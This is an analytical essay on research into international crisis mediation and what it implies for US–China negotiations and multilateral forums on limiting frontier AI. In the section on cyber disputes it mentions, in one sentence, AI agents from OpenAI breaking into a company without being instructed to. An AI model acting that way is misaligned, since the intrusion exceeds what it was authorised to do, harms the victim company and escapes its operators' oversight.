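Researchers usually sort what mediators do into three styles, though one mediator may use all of them in the same crisis.

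| Style | What the mediator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Carries messages and information, arranges meetings | The Norwegians who hosted the Oslo talks and passed messages between the two sides |
| Formulation | Proposes terms | Chester Crocker, who linked Cuban withdrawal from Angola to Namibia's independence |
| Manipulation | Uses rewards or threats | The United States, which backed the peace between Egypt and Israel with large amounts of aid |

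Beardsley and colleagues found that manipulation was the most effective mediation style for producing formal agreements and ending crises, while facilitation was the most effective for reducing tension afterwards. They concluded that mediators should combine the styles, which is reasonable advice for mediators who have the means.

*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) had already combined the historical data with an experiment. In the historical crises, mediation was associated with more compromise, more agreements and a tendency towards lower long-run tension. But researchers can decide who gets a mediator only in an experiment.

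The experiment, which Fey and Ramsay describe in a later article, used 212 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. One student played Ecuador and another Peru in a crisis modelled on the two countries' 1981 border dispute. They negotiated by computer, and the outcome could range from a return to the situation before the crisis to all-out war. Each student saw only their own side's payoffs, which depended on the outcome and on how long and severe the crisis was.

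Some pairs had no mediator. Others had a research assistant who could relay messages and act as a sounding board, but could not see either side's private payoffs. In the remaining pairs the assistant could also change the payoffs, through what the simulation called sanctions, foreign aid and arms sales.

Pairs of students reached agreement more often with a mediator than without one, whether the mediator could reward and punish them or only pass messages. But only mediators who could reward and punish shortened the crisis and left the students with better results. Those who only passed messages may have lowered the average benefit.

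The manipulators' success isn't very surprising, since they could make an agreement worth more. The message carriers' result is more informative because it suggests that helping people reach an agreement is different from helping them reach a good one. The students had no voters or generals to answer to, so the experiment leaves out much of what makes real concessions difficult.

These results are not encouraging for the United States and China. The mediation style with the largest effect on agreements requires a mediator whose rewards or threats matter to both sides, and it is hard to think of a reward from a third country that would change either government's mind about the AI race.

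### Do mediated agreements last?

Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, argued that mediation helps in the short run but can do harm in the long run. A mediator helps the parties find a deal both will accept, but may do so by creating artificial incentives. As the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, the deal can be less durable than one they would have reached alone. His tests on crises from 1918 to 2001 supported the argument.

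In a hypothetical case, a government expects 50 points from fighting on and 45 from a settlement. A mediator adds aid worth 10 points, which makes the settlement worth 55, and the government signs. When the aid stops three years later, the settlement is worth 45 again and the government has a reason to go back to war. Without the aid, the two sides might have bargained longer and found terms worth more than 50 to each, or they might have fought for three more years.

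*Sticks and carrots for peace* (2021) re-examined the published evidence for this trade-off and reached a different conclusion. Crises with manipulative mediation were followed by substantially more stability than crises without a mediator. This advantage weakened over time and was no longer statistically significant after several years, but the evidence did not show that manipulation reduced stability. Mediation without manipulation had no clear relationship with stability.

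This last result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that facilitation does most for lasting peace. Wilkenfeld and Quinn (2019), in *From Crisis Management to Conflict Resolution in Mediated International Crises*, still held that facilitation and formulation offer the best chance of reducing tension in the long term. These opposite lessons come from much the same history, so differences in statistical method probably explain much of the disagreement.

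Both sides of the dispute nevertheless find that manipulation helps at first and that the benefit fades. They disagree about whether the parties end up worse off than if they had settled on their own. Someone who needs a few years of calm, perhaps to develop better ways of verifying a limit on AI, could therefore accept a mediator's help without first deciding which side is right.

There is another reason to doubt that manipulation itself makes agreements fragile. For *Peacemaking Up Close*, Lindgren (2017) interviewed 46 people and ran an experiment in which international mediators were randomly assigned a description of a low-intensity or high-intensity conflict and asked how they would proceed. Mediators were more directive when the conflict described was intense, apparently because they worried about how much people would suffer if the fighting continued. If manipulators tend to work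 in the worst conflicts, their agreements may break down because of the conflicts rather than the manipulation.

In *Moments of Opportunity*, Greig (2001) studied when mediation succeeds between enduring rivals, which are pairs of states that clash repeatedly. The conditions that favoured short-term success differed significantly from those that favoured a longer improvement in the relationship. A moment can therefore be ripe for a ceasefire but not for reconciliation. Similarly, the conditions that allowed Washington and Beijing to agree on an incident channel may be of little use in predicting when they could agree on a training cap.

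Researchers differ on whether negotiators should accept a small agreement or hold out for a larger one. Vuković and Hopmann, whose work Wilkenfeld and Quinn review, argue that small agreements build confidence and prepare the way for broader ones. Kemp warns that in climate negotiations they can postpone the real problem. Both views have some merit for AI. An incident channel would give officials practice in working together, but models would become more capable with every year spent on modest measures.

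### Timing and political cover

Patrick Regan and Allan Stam (2000) found that mediation shortened disputes between states most when it came very early or after a long time, and less in between.

The later part of this pattern fits ripeness theory, since parties that have fought for a long time have learned how little they can gain by fighting. The early part fits less well, because a party that has just entered a dispute has hardly had time to feel stuck. But it may also not have made public promises that would be embarrassing to abandon. This suggests that a mediator need not wait for a stalemate before making an offer, although an early settlement may be easier partly because the dispute is less serious.

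*Pain, pressure and political cover* (Beardsley 2010) examines why governments accept mediators. A leader who has to make an unpopular concession can say that the mediator proposed it, or that a respected outsider thinks compromise is wise. Consistent with this explanation, mediation in crises since the First World War was more likely when seeking peace would hurt leaders politically at home and when concessions were likely.

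Mediation was also more common when a conflict was costly. But when costs were high, leaders seemed to need less political cover, presumably because their supporters could see why a compromise was necessary. By the same reasoning, a president with no casualties to point to would have more use for a mediator's proposal as political cover when explaining an AI agreement at home.

The political cover a mediator provides has limits. Trump has presented his AI policy as a way to win, and a foreign mediator's approval might only help his critics. When a concession would do a leader serious political harm at home, arbitration or a court ruling may provide better cover. Greig, Owsiak and Diehl, whose work also appears in Wilkenfeld and Quinn's review, find these more effective than mediation in such cases because the leader can say that somebody else made the decision. But neither the United States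 nor China seems likely to let a court decide how large a model it may train.

The same review reports Valeriano and Maness's argument that mediation is poorly suited to disputes over cyberattacks, partly because a government that chooses a cyberattack is already showing restraint by not using stronger means. That may be right when a government chose the attack, but it doesn't apply when AI agents break into a company without being told to, as OpenAI's did. In that case the victim's government would first want to know whether anyone intended the attack, and a trusted third party might help it find out.

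### What can a go-between add?

A mediator who can pay or threaten the parties might affect the result for obvious reasons. Governments can usually talk to each other directly, so it is less clear why carrying messages should help.

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) shows why a common explanation of how mediators help, that rivals may believe a mediator when they don't believe each other, is not enough. In the paper's example, one country makes another a single offer on how to divide something, and they go to war if the other refuses. The version below uses a scale of 100 points.

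The first country has a 40% chance of winning a war, in which the winner gets all 100 points. Whoever wins, war takes 10 points from the first country and either 10 or 50 from the second. The two amounts are equally likely, and only the second country knows which applies. If the amount is 10, the second country expects to end up with 50 points from war and will accept nothing less. If it is 50, the country expects 10 and will accept that.

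The first country can ask for 50, which the second will always accept, or it can ask for 90. If it asks for 90, half the time it gets 90 and half the time there is a war from which it expects 30, so the average is 60. Because 60 is more than 50, it asks for 90, and there is a 50% chance of war.

If the second country could show that its costs were low, it would get a better offer and there would be no war. But a country with high costs would gain by making the same claim, since it would receive 50 instead of 10 if believed. The first country knows this, so it ignores such claims.

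In Fey and Ramsay's model, a mediator can change the outcome only if she has information from a source other than the parties. Suppose she knows only what they tell her. If the first country would believe her report, the second country has the same reason to lie to her as it had to lie to its rival. If nobody would believe her report, the second country can safely tell her the truth, but doing so has no effect. Fey and Ramsay prove that the result holds whatever the mediator's preferences and however she organises the talks.

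One example from this research is Robert Gates, whom the United States sent to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. Gates shared conclusions from American intelligence and war games with both governments and told them that neither would gain from a war.

Even when a mediator has independent information, the parties must believe the mediator's report. Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that they may not believe a neutral mediator. A mediator who cares only about peace will always want to say that the other side is ready to fight, whether or not it is true, because this encourages concessions. A mediator who leans towards one party can be more convincing to it, because that party has reason to listen when someone who wants it to get more says that its rival won't give way. In Kydd's model the mediator needs enough bias to be believed, but not too much.

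Crescenzi, Kadera and Mitchell, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, tested this idea on two centuries of disputes between states and found only qualified support. Unbiased mediators could also be credible, depending on factors such as international norms and networks of international organisations. One reason may be that a mediator with a reputation to protect has something to lose by lying.

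The evidence on information is stronger, though it has a weakness. Burcu Savun estimated how much mediators knew from their embassies in the disputing countries, their trade with them and their alliances. Fey and Ramsay report her estimates:

| Mediator's information | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| Low | 6.0% |
| Medium | 18.2% |
| High | 39.7% |

The difference is very large, but some of it may be due to leverage rather than knowledge, because a country with embassies, trade and alliances on both sides also has power over them.

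Fey and Ramsay also re-examined another set of 688 disputes, most from between 1945 and 1984. An earlier analysis had found that mediation helped, but it counted arbitration and cases in which a third party brought about negotiations as mediation. When Fey and Ramsay separated these activities, passing information alone had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

Confidentiality can change this result, but only for some kinds of uncertainty. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each party is unsure how much a war would harm the other, whereas in the model by Hörner and colleagues, each is unsure how strong the other is, which affects what both can expect from fighting.

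Suppose two countries are disputing 100 points, and war would destroy 30 of them. A strong country would take the remaining 70 from a weak one, and equally matched countries would get 35 each. If half of all countries are strong, a strong country that knows nothing about its rival expects 52.5 points from war, so it would refuse an equal split of 50.

A mediator who hears from each side in private can propose equal splits to some pairs of strong countries and to some pairs in which only one is strong. A strong country offered an equal split can't tell whether its rival is also strong. If it thinks the chance of facing a weak rival is no more than about 43%, it expects at most 50 from war, which is no more than the equal split gives it, so it will accept. A weak country can therefore admit its weakness to the mediator and still sometimes get an equal split. The mediator must also be willing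 to end the talks some of the time when both sides claim to be strong, because otherwise every weak country would claim to be strong.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested mediation with a computer as the mediator. The participants knew exactly how it would respond to their messages. They told it the truth more often than they told each other, as the theory predicts, but mediation did not lead to peace more often. The best result in theory depends on complete honesty. Once a few weak players lie, some of the mediator's recommendations are no longer worth accepting, and small mistakes lead to much more conflict.

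The AI race involves both kinds of uncertainty. Washington may not know how strong China's best unreleased model is. It also can't be sure how much Xi fears losing control of AI, and no outsider could find that out unless Xi revealed it. A mediator could help most with the uncertainty about strength, particularly by running its own tests of both countries' models. But either government might refuse to allow such tests, for the same reasons that make inspections difficult.

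### When coercion backfires

When a conflict isn't ripe, Zartman suggests that a mediator can try to ripen it, if necessary by raising the pressure until the parties feel stuck. The political scientist Alan Kuperman has examined what happened when powerful outsiders did this in the 1990s. In what he calls "muscular mediation", a mediator writes a compromise and then coerces both sides into accepting it. The mediator first weakens the stronger side, then threatens to abandon the weaker one if it tries to win outright.

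In Bosnia, Serb forces captured about 70% of the country within weeks of the war starting in 1992. Sanctions on Yugoslavia, which supplied the Serb forces, did not make them accept a peace plan in 1993. In 1994 an American-brokered agreement opened the way for military aid to the Muslims and Croats, and NATO gradually increased its bombing of Serb targets. In July 1995, Serb forces attacked the Muslim enclaves inside their territory and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men from Srebrenica. Kuperman argues that outside pressure had given the Serbs a reason to act quickly, because they could see the military balance turning against them.

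By the autumn, Muslim and Croat forces held more than half the country and the Serbs were ready to negotiate, but Izetbegović, the Bosnian president, was now reluctant. In Kuperman's account, Holbrooke tried and failed to persuade him that his side had conquered as much as it could. Izetbegović gave in after the Americans threatened to withdraw their support, and the parties reached agreement at Dayton in November 1995.

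Izetbegović's decision to sign the Dayton agreement is hard to explain with ripeness theory, because his side was winning and so was not in a hurting stalemate. A defender of the theory could reply that the Americans created a stalemate by convincing him that they would not let him win. But counting a mediator's threat as a stalemate makes the theory much harder to disprove.

In Rwanda, outside powers pressed the Hutu-led government to share power with Tutsi rebels. The deal threatened a vital interest of Hutu extremists, and too few peacekeepers arrived to restrain them. No one forced the rebels to compromise instead of pursuing victory. The genocide that began in April 1994 killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi.

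Kuperman concludes that coercive mediation is most likely to backfire when the deal threatens a vital interest of one side, that side can attack its opponent's civilians, and the mediator has not sent enough troops to stop it. This seems plausible, but the killers' motives are hard to establish. Serb commanders had wanted the enclaves since the start of the war and might have attacked them anyway.

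No mediator could use this method on the United States and China, because the mediator must be far stronger than the parties. But pressure could backfire in a similar way without any violence. A government that expected its rivals or allies to force it to stop training stronger models next year would have a reason to train as many as possible this year.

### Hard cases, easy cases and superpowers

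Mediators don't choose their cases at random, and this can make them look much worse or much better than they are. Suppose there are 100 easy disputes and 100 hard ones. Without a mediator, 70% of the easy disputes and 20% of the hard ones end in agreement. A mediator adds 10 percentage points to both rates. If mediators take 20 easy disputes and 80 hard ones, they get 40 agreements out of 100. The remaining 100 disputes, which have no mediator, produce 60. A researcher who compared only these totals would conclude that mediation prevents agreement, although it made agreement more likely in both kinds of dispute.

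Mediators can also get too much credit for an agreement. *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley, 2006) gives the example of the 1978 Camp David talks, after which many people credited President Jimmy Carter with transforming relations between Egypt and Israel. But the two countries had learned how destructive war was by fighting several, and the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had already made a risky visit to Jerusalem in 1977. Carter may have helped, but he was mediating between leaders who had begun to move towards peace. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, by contrast, a series of mediators failed between 1998 and 2002, but the war involved seven states and several rebel groups, so their failure doesn't show that mediation is useless.

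Researchers can try to correct for this by modelling which disputes get mediated, but they don't agree on the pattern. Beardsley's 2006 results suggested that mediation happens when the problems are manageable enough for success to be likely, or when a party has a devious reason for talking, such as gaining time. In the later work that Wilkenfeld and Quinn review, mediators go mostly to the hardest conflicts. A correction that assumes one of these patterns will give misleading results if the other is true.

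The crisis data also contain no direct measure of ripeness, so researchers testing Zartman's theory on hundreds of cases have to use substitutes, such as casualties, the length of a conflict or the balance of power. But two governments can suffer the same losses and draw different conclusions from them. A weak statistical result may therefore mean either that the theory is wrong or that the substitute is poor. Connolly and Doyle got closer to what leaders believed by studying speeches and newspapers in detail for Northern Ireland, but their work would be hard to repeat for 512 crises.

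Few of the cases closely resemble the rivalry between the United States and China. Wilkenfeld and Quinn find that mediation was especially effective in long-running conflicts between 1918 and 2015, but the effect came from Cold War conflicts and does not appear in later ones. Their preliminary figures for 1990–2015 also differ widely by type of conflict. The estimated chance of mediation was 69% when proxy forces were involved and 35% when they were not, but the chance of a formal agreement was only 13% with proxy forces, compared with 35% without them.

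More recent mediation has even less in common with a contest between two great powers. *Mediation in 2025*, by Peter, D'Amico and colleagues, analysed 1,344 mediation events in eight places, including Sudan, Syria and Yemen, and found that mediation between states increasingly takes place inside civil wars with foreign involvement.

*Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) examined how states behaved at the start of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019, with or without a mediator. States were more likely to answer restraint with restraint when the stakes were low. If that also holds for AI, a government could try a small unilateral step, such as reporting one of its own incidents first, and see whether the other government follows. The other government would be less likely to match a unilateral pause in training, because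 each side may believe that its survival is at stake.

The argument about mediators probably applies to AI better than the statistics do, because officials can have the same reasons to mislead a mediator whether or not there is a war. In talks about AI, they might want to hide how far behind their country is or how worried they are.

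## Third countries and the United Nations as mediators and parties

Few outsiders could push the United States and China into an AI agreement, but several could host their talks, suggest terms or test their models. Third countries also matter as parties, because a strict limit on frontier AI would eventually have to cover every country able to build it.

### Could anyone put pressure on both?

Manipulation, the mediation style with the largest measured effect on agreements, requires a mediator who has something both sides want or fear. The countries that supply the chip industry come closest to meeting this requirement. Advanced AI chips depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Japanese chemicals. If all four suppliers refused to sell, both sides would struggle to get new chips.

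The refusal would hurt the United States more, since export controls already keep much of the best equipment from China. That would help a mediator, because the side that is ahead needs more persuading. But the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and all three have joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Taiwan is in an even weaker position, since China claims the island and Taiwan needs American weapons to resist.

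Large markets could also threaten to stop buying from developers whose government rejects a deal. In the earlier example, racing was worth 13.9 points more than the deal to a confident leader. Suppose racing would be worth 4 points less to that leader without the European market, 3 less without India, 3 less without Japan, and 4 less without a group of smaller markets. Together they could remove 14 points, just enough to make the deal more attractive than racing, but the threat would fail if any one of them dropped out. Each would also be tempted to drop out, because its companies could then buy the best models while their competitors could not.

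Washington is currently the one applying pressure. By August 2026 the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI, according to *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (China Economic Review, 2026), which cites Reuters. The draft warned that they would lose their place in the American coalition if they also joined China's. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), a Chinese state-media article, quoted observers who called this a futile gamble. Participants at a July meeting at Brookings said that many members of Pax Silica mainly want assurance that they will keep their access to American models. Governments in that position are unlikely to threaten their supplier.

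### Hosts, go-betweens and testers

Mediators need less power for facilitation and formulation. A good candidate would have access to both governments, enough technical knowledge to follow the subject, and some trust on each side.

Singapore has most of what a mediator needs. It hosted the 2015 meeting between Xi and Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, and Trump's 2018 summit with Kim Jong Un of North Korea. In April 2025 it brought together AI researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, who drew up shared priorities for safety research. It also has an AI safety institute. But Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and hosts data centres affected by the American chip rule of November, so it has its own interests to protect.

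Switzerland has more experience as a neutral host. It has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, and it hosted the American–Chinese tariff talks in Geneva in May 2025. Geneva will also host the next summit in the international AI series, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. But the failed AI talks of 2024 took place there too. Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, calls them "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and blames poor diplomatic preparation. A more active facilitator could have asked each government beforehand what it wanted to discuss and whom it was sending.

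The United Kingdom has the most relevant technical knowledge. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, sometimes with its American counterpart, and the British government brought both the United States and China to the first AI summit in 2023. Britain is a close military and intelligence ally of the United States, so Beijing has good reason to regard it as partisan. By Kydd's argument about bias, the same alliance could make Britain more believable in Washington. An American president might listen if British testers reported that a Chinese model was safer than American officials feared.

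Beijing would give the same report little weight if it concerned an American model. Two testers might therefore work better than one. British and Singaporean teams, for example, could separately run the same tests on American and Chinese models and compare results before telling anyone else. This would produce the kind of independent information that Fey and Ramsay's mediator needs, but neither Washington nor Beijing has offered outsiders such access to its most secret models.

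Among the Gulf states, Qatar hosted the talks that led to the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban, and Oman hosted secret American–Iranian talks in 2013. There appears to be no public record of either mediating on AI. Oman is a founding member of the new Chinese-led AI organisation, while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have joined Pax Silica. The Emirates have money and large data centres but depend on Washington for chips. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) ran alongside a headline about Washington relaxing its chip curbs for the Emirates after their support in the Iran conflict. After such a favour, the Emirates would find it hard to look impartial to Beijing.

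The UN Secretariat has access to everyone and long experience of mediation, including in El Salvador. But it has a trust problem in Washington, where the Trump administration rejects the global role China wants for the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the founding of the Chinese-led organisation and called it a "natural development" of an initiative by Xi, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That was probably a courtesy to the host, but it won't have reassured American officials. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor could make a fresh start.

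Singapore or Switzerland would probably be enough as host for talks on an incident channel, since the two governments already agree on the idea and mostly need to settle the details. Hosting alone would help much less in talks on a training cap.

### Unofficial experts and scientific panels

Former officials and academics can discuss ideas that governments are not ready to propose, in unofficial talks that diplomats call "Track II". The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, one of the American participants, says that it rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and that governments can deny any connection with its results. Both sides have worried that terrorists or criminals could use AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Hass says that some meetings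 seem to achieve nothing, and then progress comes in a jump.

Other unofficial talks have gone further towards formulation. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI development, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Official negotiators could start from such a text, but the scientists could not promise that any laboratory would respect it, because they were not valid spokesmen in Zartman's sense.

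It is hard to judge how much these dialogues influence governments, because most of the evidence comes from participants, who are likely to think their meetings matter. Still, the Oslo channel also began with academics. An AI dialogue would look more promising if officials from both governments began quietly attending or asking participants to discuss particular questions.

Scientific panels offer an account of the danger that neither government wrote. The UN General Assembly set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The panel warned that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report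 on AI governance* (2026).

After an AI accident, a panel like this could help the two governments diagnose the problem similarly, which an agreement requires. But the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States voting against. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that such a body loses authority if it fails to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Washington opposed the panel from the start, so the panel already has a legitimacy problem with the country whose models matter most. The panel also has no power to inspect unreleased models.

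Participants in the July meeting at Brookings noticed that international forums were converging on a similar list of risks, partly because of the UN report and the *International AI Safety Report*. The convergence is a little less impressive than it sounds because Bengio chairs both reports.

### Who has to feel stuck?

An observer of two rivals can ask whether both feel trapped and whether both see a way out. When many governments negotiate, those questions don't make sense for most of them. Lesotho, for example, isn't trying to win the AI race, so it can't be in a stalemate over it, but it might still have a vote on a treaty.

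It helps to ask what each government could do to a deal:

| Role | Examples | Does it have to feel stuck? | How it could damage a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds frontier models | United States, China | Yes, if pain is what makes it accept a cap | By refusing to join |
| Supplies or hosts chips | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, the Emirates | No, but it must accept some lost business | By supplying a country that cheats |
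| Could build strong models later | France, Japan, India | Not at first | By continuing while others stop |
| Mainly uses AI | Most states | No | By blocking a text that needs unanimity |

Connolly and Doyle's idea of a critical mass fits this better than Zartman's requirement that all parties perceive a stalemate. For a training cap, the critical mass would be the two leading developers and the main chip suppliers.

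The stricter an agreement's training limit, the fewer states it can leave out. Dozens of countries could afford enough chips to exceed the strictest proposed limit within days, but not the loosest. An agreement with a strict limit would therefore need far more members, or a way to keep chips from non-members.

Negotiating rules can give a veto to a state whose participation the deal doesn't require. In 1996 India blocked a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Two of them, the United States and China, signed in 1996 but have never ratified, so it is still not in force thirty years later.

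A rule that all of 44 states must ratify a treaty is hard to meet even when every state is keen. If each state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would do so would be only about 10%.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 handled the problem better. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were damaging the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it that September. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century.

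No country had to bear the costs first, because the protocol would take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, by which date the parties covered more than 80% of consumption. The negotiators did not require any particular country to ratify, although a few very large consumers could in practice have blocked the protocol by staying out.

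The protocol also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later restricted trade in some products containing them. Suppose staying out saves a country 10 points, but it loses 2.5 points in trade for every tenth of the world market that joins. If a fifth of the market has joined, the country loses only 5 points and is still better off outside, but at two-thirds it loses almost 17 and would do better to join. The tipping point in this example is 40%, and the entry rule ensured that the agreement started well above it.

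Trade penalties alone did not persuade every country to join. Poorer countries got ten extra years to make the cuts, but China and India stayed out until richer members agreed in 1990 to pay much of the cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

An AI version would probably measure computing power instead of consumption. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had counted, and China about 15%. On those figures, a two-thirds rule could bring a treaty into force without China but not without the United States. The threshold would have to be above 85% to require both. Negotiators who wanted neither country to be bound without the other might therefore choose 90%, which would also give each a veto.

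The trade penalty could work against smaller countries, since a few suppliers could refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members, but it would be hard to use against the United States, which designs most of those chips. Open models also limit its effect, because anyone can download one without buying anything from a member.

Limiting CFCs also demanded much less of the producing countries' governments than limiting frontier AI would. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of the cuts to the United States would far exceed their cost, even if no other country made them. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, but a government that stops training stronger AI models has no equivalent product to switch to and may fall behind if others continue. The Montreal Protocol shows how to bring in the remaining countries once the largest ones are willing, but it is less helpful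 for persuading the largest ones.

### Where the multilateral talks stand

By December 2026 governments had no shortage of places to discuss AI.

| Forum | Members | What it can do | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Discuss, and seek "common understandings" | Sent working-level officials in 2026 | Supports the UN as the main channel |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess evidence | Voted against its membership | Voted for it |
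| AI summit series | Varies by summit | Issue voluntary declarations | Signed in 2023 and 2026, refused in 2025 | Signed in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | Open to European and other states | Bind its parties, but not on national defence | Signed in 2024, has not ratified | Has not signed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members by November 2026 | Coordinate policy and standards for civilian AI | Outside, and discourages partners from joining | Founder and host |

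The Global Dialogue is the most inclusive forum. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The participants had little common ground. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted to base AI governance on human rights law, but the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention it. Access to the technology was the most promising shared theme. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings.

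Many UN members worry about being left without advanced AI, which is a different pain from the one in ripeness theory. They could see a UN limit on frontier AI as another way of shutting them out if it made advanced AI scarcer. Money and access might persuade them to join, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did for China and India.

South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the second session of the Global Dialogue on AI on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities in time for a UN review that September. That is harder than running a conference. The Dialogue has no mandate yet for a third session.

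The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, focused on extreme risks, and both the United States and China signed its declaration. Later summits covered a broader range of subjects. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, endorsed the Paris statement of 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not (Arab News, *Global AI governance at a crossroads*). *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) credits the Paris and Delhi summits with widening participation. Brookings sees a clear move from safety towards innovation and the promotion of national companies. Both descriptions seem accurate, and they are probably connected, because more governments will sign a text that requires less of them.

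The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these projects that is a legally binding treaty on AI and human rights. Its signatories include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and Magliveras (2026) found in August that it had none. Even if it entered into force, it would do little to limit frontier models, since it concerns how AI affects rights, democracy and the courts.

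China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members by August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Iran. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 members in November. Most are developing countries, and none is a leading Western power. China is offering members practical help, including 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua.

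WAICO's council is supposed to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting are enough. In principle it could therefore adopt rules over some members' objections, which the UN Dialogue cannot. Magliveras points out that the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China ratified on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. If WAICO started with three members, two of them could hold a valid meeting, so its early decisions might be little guide to what the other founders want. Several participants in the Brookings meeting thought WAICO was more for show than a source of clear commitments. It also excludes military AI, so it could not oversee the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions.

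Washington signs multilateral texts when it agrees with their contents. It held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2026, and that September the group's innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement supporting innovation and workforce training, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The administration seems to object less to multilateral meetings than to bodies that might constrain American companies.

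### The two powers first, or a wider coalition?

The simplest argument for starting with the United States and China is that they build the models, and all other countries together couldn't limit frontier AI without them. A deal between them also needs only two governments to agree. Singer accepts that some safeguards, such as better security at biology laboratories, have to be global, but thinks the two countries must lay the foundation first. Participants in the Brookings meeting similarly doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

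In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a conference in Geneva. Other countries then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. India never joined, objecting that the treaty let a few states keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else. An AI deal that froze the American and Chinese lead would invite the same complaint from France, India or the United Arab Emirates.

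The case for a wider coalition is strongest if the United States and China are far from ready to agree. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit he proposed ways of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. He had met Xi Jinping the day before, but the Canadian account of the meeting named no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that Britain help such efforts. No middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

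Third countries have begun with declarations. Canada joined the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November, alongside other governments and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to Nichols's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The version published as Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe and widely available. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* questions what the declaration can achieve without enforcement. Including developers could still be useful, because a company could agree to tests that its own government has no plans to require.

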